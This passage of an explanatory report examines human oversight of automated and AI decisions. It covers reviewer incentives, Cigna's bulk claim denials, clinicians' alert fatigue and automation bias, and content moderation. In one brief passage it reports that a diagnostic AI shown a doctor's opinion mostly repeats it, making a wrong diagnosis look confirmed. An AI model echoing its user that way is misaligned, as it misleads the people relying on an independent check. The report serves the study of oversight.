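Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton, they conclude that a rational employer may limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. Other schemes, such as a prize for a perfect batch, can at best slow this growth.

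The proof assumes that pay never drops below zero. At an error rate of 1%, fining reviewers $167 for each missed error would restore the incentive. A diligent reviewer would lose about 67 cents per decision in fines, which a modest wage could cover. But few people would accept such terms, and those who did would have a reason to overrule any doubtful decision, including correct ones.

Professional pride might also keep people checking, but in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. The same people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident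 in their own judgement. A reviewer can therefore look less carefully and still overrule the AI too readily.

Reviewers' effort depends on how accurate they believe the AI is, as well as on its actual accuracy. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' misperception of the AI's ability affects their effort. In the dollar example, reviewers who think 5% of decisions are wrong will keep checking even when the true figure is 1%. An employer who tells them the true error rate may remove their reason to check.

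*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes that employers plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If the employer in the example plants errors in 5% of the decisions and pays $50 for each one the reviewer corrects, a check earns at least $1.50 on average, however good the AI is. Because the employer knows where the planted errors are, it no longer has to guess who deserves credit for a correct answer. The scheme also needs a penalty for false objections, because otherwise a reviewer could collect every bonus by objecting to everything.

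### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known example of alleged rubber-stamping is the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checked each test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor described the process as "We literally click and submit" and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

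PxDx relied on a list of matching codes, which is much simpler than a modern AI model, but its doctors had the same role as any reviewer who approves automated decisions. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth, so Cigna had previously paid many small claims. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) warns that performance metrics and rewards at work may inadvertently shape how people rely on AI. Cigna's scorecard rewarded speed, so a doctor who took the time to open the files would have scored worse.

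Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their case, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

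Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of an algorithm to deny claims. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let some of them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. He dismissed their claim for benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Cigna had argued that it met the requirement for a medical director's decision because its doctors used the algorithm. Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled only on whether the patients had stated a plausible case, so he did not settle what the doctors did.

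The case was still undecided in August 2026. Another patient withdrew that month, and *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that two named plaintiffs remained. In it, both sides proposed March 2027 for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

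If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors changed almost none of the system's decisions, right or wrong. Their review would then have had little effect on accuracy, though patients received letters with a doctor's signature. How much harm this did depends on how many denials were wrong, which ProPublica's figures do not show. At least one probably was. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial of a vitamin D test, but an outside reviewer later found that the test had been medically necessary. Few patients would have got that far, since Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

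### How to tell rubber-stamping from agreement

Reviewers should approve nearly everything from a very accurate system, so a high approval rate does not prove that they are failing to examine its decisions. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 decisions. A perfect reviewer approves 980 and corrects all 20 errors. A reviewer who objects to 20 decisions at random also approves 980, but will probably correct none of the errors.

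If an independent audit has measured how often the AI is wrong, the reviewers' approval rate shows the largest share of errors they could have caught. Reviewers catch an error only by rejecting a decision, so the share they catch is at most their rejection rate divided by the AI's error rate. For example, if the audit finds that 10% of the AI's decisions are wrong and reviewers approve 99% of decisions, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

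A manager can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting errors among the AI's decisions. These can be altered outputs or real mistakes from the past, which are harder for reviewers to recognise as a test. The manager must stop each planted decision before it takes effect. If a reviewer approves all of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate is very probably below 14%. The test also needs decisions known to be right, since otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Planting too many errors inflates the measured catch rate, because people find more targets when targets are common. The faulty risk scores in Allegheny County tested reviewers in a similar way by accident.

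Reading time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds but might be able to compare two codes, so such a short time shows a failure to review only if the review required reading the file. Logs of which documents the reviewer opened would help settle that. Long times prove little, since a reviewer who must spend a minimum time on each case can leave the page open and do something else.

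Known bad cases can also help identify the cause. A manager can give the same cases to several reviewers and show the AI's recommendation to only some of them, much as Skitka's team compared students with and without the aid. If reviewers reject the bad cases without the recommendation but approve them with it, they can recognise the errors, but the recommendation stops them from doing so. A catch rate that falls during a shift suggests fatigue. If reviewers approve the bad cases even without the recommendation, while rested and with a bonus at stake, they probably lack the skill or information to recognise the errors, and telling them to pay closer attention will not help.

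## What happens to clinicians who review alerts and AI diagnoses?

Clinicians mainly review two kinds of automated judgement. Hospital software may warn a doctor who is prescribing a drug about an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can heed or dismiss the warning. Other systems suggest a diagnosis, which the doctor can accept or reject. Clinicians dismiss most medication warnings, often rightly, yet in experiments they accept many wrong diagnoses. The evidence on warnings comes mainly from hospital and clinic records, while the evidence on wrong diagnoses comes almost entirely from simulations, because researchers cannot ethically plant errors in real patients' care.

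### How often clinicians dismiss medication alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of real prescribing. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. This share varied widely by type of alert. In the studies that checked, at least 63% of allergy alert overrides were judged appropriate, compared with at most 57% for alerts about prescribing for older patients. For drug interaction alerts, the share ranged from none to 95%.

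Recent figures are similar. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates can exceed 90%. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied one alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 60% of the time.

An override doesn't always mean the clinician ignored the advice. Clinicians most often overrode the blood-pressure alert because they wanted to repeat the measurement first. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians often gave the reason "will adjust dose as recommended". They meant to act on the alert, but the software still recorded an override.

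### Why a 90% override rate can be right

If 90% of alerts are irrelevant, a clinician who judges every alert correctly will override 90% of them. Some alerts are irrelevant because of how they were built. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant for hospital admissions but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because the patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for admission.

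A clinician who overrides nine in ten alerts at random has the same override rate as the perfect one. Knowing how many overrides were appropriate helps, but this figure can be falsely reassuring. Suppose clinicians override a share *o* of alerts, and a share *a* of those overrides is appropriate. They have then wrongly overridden *o(1 − a)* of all alerts. Even if every alert they accepted was important, the share of important alerts that they overrode is

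o(1 − a) / [o(1 − a) + (1 − o)]

If some of the accepted alerts were unimportant, the true share is higher. The table applies this formula to three studies from the review by Poly and colleagues and to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care.

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, as a share of all alerts | Important alerts overridden, at least |
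|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose alerts in intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10% | 60% |
| Several types at one academic hospital | 96.2% | 84.5% | 15% | 80% |
| Kidney-related dose alerts for outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55% | 72% |
| Interaction alerts in primary care | 60.0% | 68.2% | 19% | 32% |

In intensive care, nearly nine in ten overrides were appropriate, but clinicians overrode most of the alerts that mattered. The primary-care figure may be too pessimistic, because the study checked only the overrides of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Their inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

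Even so, clinicians made far fewer mistakes than they would have by obeying every alert. Of every 100 dose alerts in intensive care, they rightly overrode about 83 and wrongly overrode about 10. Obeying every alert would have been better only if wrongly overriding one did more than about eight times as much harm as needlessly changing a prescription. That may be true of alerts about potentially fatal overdoses, but not of most dose alerts.

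Alerts can still be useful when clinicians dismiss most of them, since the few they heed may prevent errors. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria, and few measured whether patients fared better.

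### Why clinicians stop responding

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible causes of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest, or they may get used to a particular alert and stop noticing it. The researchers used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City.

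In a typical year, each clinician received about 4,200 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and nearly 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Spending half a minute on each would take about 43 hours a year. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

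Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so three more would cut it by about two thirds. The likelihood also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, though they would have if clinicians had simply got used to them.

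These results favour the first explanation, at least for reminders. But the study compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders, and those clinicians may have differed in other ways. Clinicians also accepted so few drug alerts to begin with that the acceptance rate could hardly fall further.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) also said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. One participant said they had no alert fatigue because the system's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

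### Fewer alerts and hard stops

Cutting irrelevant alerts can make prescribing safer. In one of the randomised trials that Bell and colleagues reviewed, nine Dutch intensive care units showed doctors interaction alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients then received 12% fewer of these combinations. Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so in the other four the trial added alerts rather than cutting them.

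Deciding which alerts to cut can be hard even when doctors agree on which ones they dislike. In a hospital survey, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), the second most unpopular alert warned that prescribing seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's reimbursement. The hospital removed two types of alert that it considered unimportant for safety. If managers don't cut alerts, staff may disable or avoid them, and so lose the true alarms along with the false ones. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), nurses in some studies did this because they had found earlier alarms exhausting.

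Hospitals can also turn an alert into a hard stop, which the clinician either cannot dismiss or can get past only by taking an extra step, such as making a phone call. With a full hard stop, the clinician cannot override a mistaken block. If the primary-care clinic's interaction alerts had been hard stops, they would have blocked about two sound prescriptions for every unsound one among the overrides the researchers checked.

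Hard stops work well when a mistaken block does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital where doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They called after only 3% of alerts, and the hospital saved about $184,000 over two years, not counting doctors' time on the phone.

A mistaken block on a drug can do more harm. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of a nearly hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert reduced these prescriptions, but it also delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it and led clinicians to stop warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early. The review does not count the delays and mistaken stops as worse patient outcomes, but an untreated infection or an unplanned break from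 a blood thinner can be dangerous.

How often hard stops appear probably matters too. One study in a review covered by TechTarget attributed clinicians' acceptance of hard stops to their rarity. The review advised hospitals to involve users in designing hard stops and to check carefully for harm.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

Clinicians dismiss most medication alerts but may trust a wrong diagnosis from an AI, probably because they respond to each system according to how useful it usually is. Most alerts interrupt them for no good reason, whereas a diagnostic AI is usually right and answers a question they already have. Dismissing alerts and trusting the AI both save time, but they lead to mistakes in the unusual cases when an alert is important or a diagnosis is wrong.

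There is some evidence of this from real practice. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of patients received unnecessary treatment. These clinicians corrected a larger share of errors than those in most of the simulations, perhaps because they could examine both the tracing and the patient.

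In simulations, experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy was about 80% when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, it was 82% and 46%. These figures do not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without suggestions.

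Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure unaided performance. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a systematically biased AI reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. Clinicians who also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used were 63.9% accurate, but the improvement over 61.7% could be due to chance.

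Training in AI does not prevent the problem either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

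One case involved a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The physician Azra Bihorac (2026) recounts in *When you work with intelligent machines* that the altered suggestion was the nerve disease ALS, supported by the result of a test that did not appear in the case.

Doctors who received sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger, at about 28 points if the other cases were unaffected. Doctors who received sound suggestions also named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. These differences appeared even though using the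 AI was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult it.

Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed suggestions were worse than no suggestions.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six suggestions again contained planted errors, this time for all 72 doctors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic light. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested both cues together, but the case ratings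 seem more promising, because an average cannot show which suggestion to doubt.

### Failing to notice that an AI is unreliable

A doctor who misses a single error might still notice over many patients that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels meant nothing, and participants saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

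In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered if they received the drug and 20% if they did not, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The doctors gave the drug to 89% of patients with that label but only 56% of the others. If they had treated the second group as often as the first, each doctor would have had about five more recoveries on average.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. On average, they rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the right answer was 0 for both.

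Following the labels made the mistake harder to discover. To see that the drug was useless, a doctor had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" group, 70 in the first experiment and 68 in the second, were close to its 70% recovery rate. Many of the doctors may have confused the recovery rate with the drug's effect, as people also do without AI.

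Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the labels, since they knew nothing about the invented disease and had no other information about the patients. They might have been more sceptical if the researchers had described the AI as experimental. But their final ratings are harder to excuse, because by then they had seen the outcomes of all 60 patients.

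In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied a familiar task with an AI that gradually failed. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

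The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something was wrong. The researchers set the AI's answers themselves, so the results do not depend on how good AI was when they ran the experiment in 2023 and 2024.

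Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

In the first block, participants with the AI scored below the AI's 90%. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its answers.

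The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the participants' 58% accuracy there is also the share of its errors they caught. If they caught the same share in the first block, they must have overruled about 16% of the AI's right answers. At these rates, a reviewer improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. This estimate is rough because the mismatched pictures may have changed the share of errors caught in the last block.

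### Why judging first did not help

A common recommendation is for clinicians to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In a test by Schlicker and colleagues, half of the participants classified each heart sound before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their classification. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%, while those who judged first scored 52%, close to chance. Their first answers had not become less accurate over the four blocks, so they must have abandoned right answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in those first answers had fallen sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they doubted their own judgement instead of the system's, perhaps because they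 knew about its 96% accuracy.

The result gives reason to doubt that judging first works as a safeguard, but it is not strong enough to show that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and the large difference came from ten recordings with an AI that was never right. The participants also had no patient to examine. Judging first may still help doctors keep their skills, which this experiment did not measure.

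A second simulation also found no clear benefit. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 US doctors worked through written cases, and either the doctor or the AI gave the first opinion. Doctors scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. In a smaller analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had gone first. An AI that sees the doctor's opinion may simply agree with it, which can make a wrong diagnosis look confirmed. A hospital that wants two independent opinions must therefore also hide the doctor's opinion from the AI.

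### When clinicians and AI do better together

Randomised trials in real practice have found that AI helps doctors detect more breast cancers and bowel growths. In a simulation reported in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays before and after seeing an AI's markings. The doctors recognised 55% of the hardest cases unaided. The share rose to 85% when it included cases they sent for a CT scan after seeing the AI's markings.

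The doctors did better with the AI than alone, but they still rejected some of its correct findings. In 339 of the hard cases, they first answered that the lung was not collapsed. After the AI marked the collapse, they ordered a scan in 211 of these cases but not in the other 128. All of the AI's markings were correct because the researchers had left out images that it got wrong. The AI alone would therefore have found every case, and the experiment could not measure how often doctors would have followed its errors.

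Doctors gained less from AI when they had to work out a diagnosis from a whole case history. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let some of them use GPT-4. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. Checking a suggested diagnosis takes more work than looking again at a spot the AI has marked on an image, because the doctor has to weigh the diagnosis against all the evidence in the case.

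Experience may help clinicians resist wrong AI advice. In a study described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced primary care doctors did this better than medical students. The researchers think this is because experts check the AI's reasoning against what they know, while novices may treat the reasoning itself as evidence. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, perhaps because the AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", with no reasoning to check.

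Few studies have found that doctors and AI together do better than either alone. Vinas and colleagues cite some, but note that they usually involved AI systems with low error rates. In one of them, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined lists of diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately for written cases. The combined lists were more accurate than those of either group, because the doctors often had the right diagnosis when the models did not. The doctors never saw the models' answers, so they could not abandon a right diagnosis because of a wrong answer from a model.

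## What does content moderation show about human review at scale?

Content moderators decide far more cases than clinicians do and spend far less time on each. They check posts on online platforms against the law and the platform's rules, and remove those that break either. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads. Watching 20 seconds of each would have taken about 370,000 full-time moderators. At the end of 2024, TikTok had 5,807 moderators in the EU, down from 6,354 in its previous update, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*.

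### From detection to appeal

Software removes posts it classifies as clear violations. Doubtful posts and many that users report go into a queue for a moderator to decide on. Users can then appeal. At Meta, appeals usually go to a person, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. It also reports that language models have taken over about half of Meta's human review requests this year. Meta wants AI to do more than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

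Automated systems took down 153 million of TikTok's 175 million removed videos. When software removes a post by itself, a person usually sees the case only if the user appeals.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many decisions a person has examined. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million records platforms had filed in an EU database and found that software had enforced the vast majority of decisions. But the records are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it had made them almost instantly.

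### Seconds per decision, and frequent disagreement

Moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. At ten seconds per decision, a moderator working eight hours without breaks would make 2,880.

Even people with more time often disagree. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets from September 2022 as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. In one analysis of 423 tweets that at least one annotator had labelled hateful, all three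 had given that label to only 103.

If reviewers disagree about what a rule means, some of their "errors" are minority interpretations of it. More time or closer attention won't remove these, though clearer rules might.

Moderators also have to find rare violations. On average across the eight languages studied, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about one in 345. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested could not reliably remove hateful tweets without also removing many harmless ones, but they ranked tweets well by how likely they were to be hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Moderators who read only those would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, which would use their time much better and should also reduce the tendency to miss rare targets.

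The researchers simulated moderators working through a ranked queue, with popular tweets moved up. Each moderator judged 100 tweets an hour, and three had to judge each tweet. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, review would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they see, and it doesn't count harmless tweets they remove by mistake. It therefore shows how many hateful tweets could reach a reviewer in time, which is the most that review could achieve.

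### What the published error rates count

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025, a standard template has included three indicators. *Precision* is the share of removed posts that did break the rules, *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed, and *accuracy* is normally the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave posts up. The table shows what four platforms reported for the second half of 2025, as collected by Trujillo and colleagues.

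| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported accuracy that rounds to 100% while missing almost half of the violations. This is possible because nearly all posts are harmless. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, software that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate. YouTube's recall (the share of violations it catches) is so low that the company may have defined the term in an unusual way.

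TikTok's 93.8% recall may also mean less than it seems. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the same figure as the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without prior human review. If TikTok calculated it from the violations it had found, the figure excludes violations that nobody noticed.

"Accuracy" is also a problem because the DSA doesn't define it, as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, points out. A platform could report the share of its decisions that were not overturned on appeal, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. Another platform could have people re-examine a random sample of removals, which costs more but doesn't depend on who complains.

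Outside researchers have found much larger gaps. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers examined posts from Bluesky, a social network that uses both software and people to moderate posts. They judged 83.7% of the moderated posts unsafe and the rest, about one in six, harmless. They also judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. The result was worse at Twitter in 2022, where only 20.4% of the hateful tweets studied by Tonneau and colleagues were gone five months after posting, and users had probably deleted some of those themselves.

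Both studies measure the result of a whole pipeline, so they can't show how many of the missed posts a moderator saw and approved, and how many the software never queued for review. Hiring better moderators would fix only the first kind of failure.

### Language models against moderators

In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues compared six AI models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos in a dozen languages. Both had to identify videos that some advertisers avoid, such as those that show drugs or violence or are made for children. The researchers work for Zefr, a company in this business. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The human reviewers scored 0.98 and cost $974. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, one of the two best models, scored 0.91 and cost $28.

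These scores imply roughly 160 mistakes by the model and 40 by the people, so using people cost about $8 more for each mistake avoided. That is cheap if a mistake closes someone's business account, but expensive if it only puts an advert beside the wrong video. About three quarters of the model's mistakes were false alarms, so people could have corrected most of its mistakes by checking only the videos it flagged.

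The comparison probably favors the human reviewers. A senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their decisions, and someone who sees a decision before judging it may be inclined to agree. The models had to match labels that came mostly from the same reviewers. These models were also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

Still, the models' mistakes show where people had an advantage. Two models misclassified a video about a "grass dealer", a lawn-care company, as drug-related. All six made the same mistake with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction, and the models generally did worse in languages other than English. But one human reviewer failed to recognise a fictional serial killer whom all the models identified.

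Tonneau and colleagues found similar weaknesses in text. GPT-5.1, a more recent model, caught most hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones. The specialised classifiers confused insults with attacks on protected groups and flagged tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it. Someone who repeats a slur to object to it, or uses it ironically, may therefore have their post removed unless a reviewer understands the context.

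By November 2026, Meta was saying that its newer moderation systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts they shouldn't.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose moderators are wrong on 5% of both ordinary and difficult posts, while the AI is wrong on 3.5% of ordinary posts and 12% of difficult ones. If one post in ten is difficult, the AI's overall error rate is 4.35%, which is 13% lower than the moderators'. Replacing the moderators with the AI would reduce the overall error rate but more than double the errors for users who write difficult posts. Error rates for each language and type of post would show whether this is happening.

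### Harm to moderators

Moderators have to look at beheadings, child abuse and other violence. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), psychologists note that moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, including intrusive memories of what they saw. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one such moderator, a patient in Barcelona. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a lawsuit in which US moderators said the work had traumatised them.

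Surveys and case reports cannot show how much of the illness the work caused, because some moderators may have been unwell before they started. It is plausible that the work caused some of it, since other jobs that expose people to suffering, such as police work, carry similar risks.

Symptoms alone don't show whether the harm also makes moderators less accurate. A distressed moderator might look away too soon and miss violations, or become so used to violence that milder cases seem acceptable. Another might remove anything doubtful. A platform could test for this by giving moderators the same set of known cases before and after months of exposure, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who had reviewed only spam. The harm is a drawback of human review even if accuracy doesn't suffer. Blurring images might reduce the harm, but could also hide details that a moderator needs.

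### How attackers use the reviewers

People can exploit moderators' authority, for example by reporting harmless posts in large numbers. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government. Some members had also impersonated their targets and then reported the real accounts as fake.

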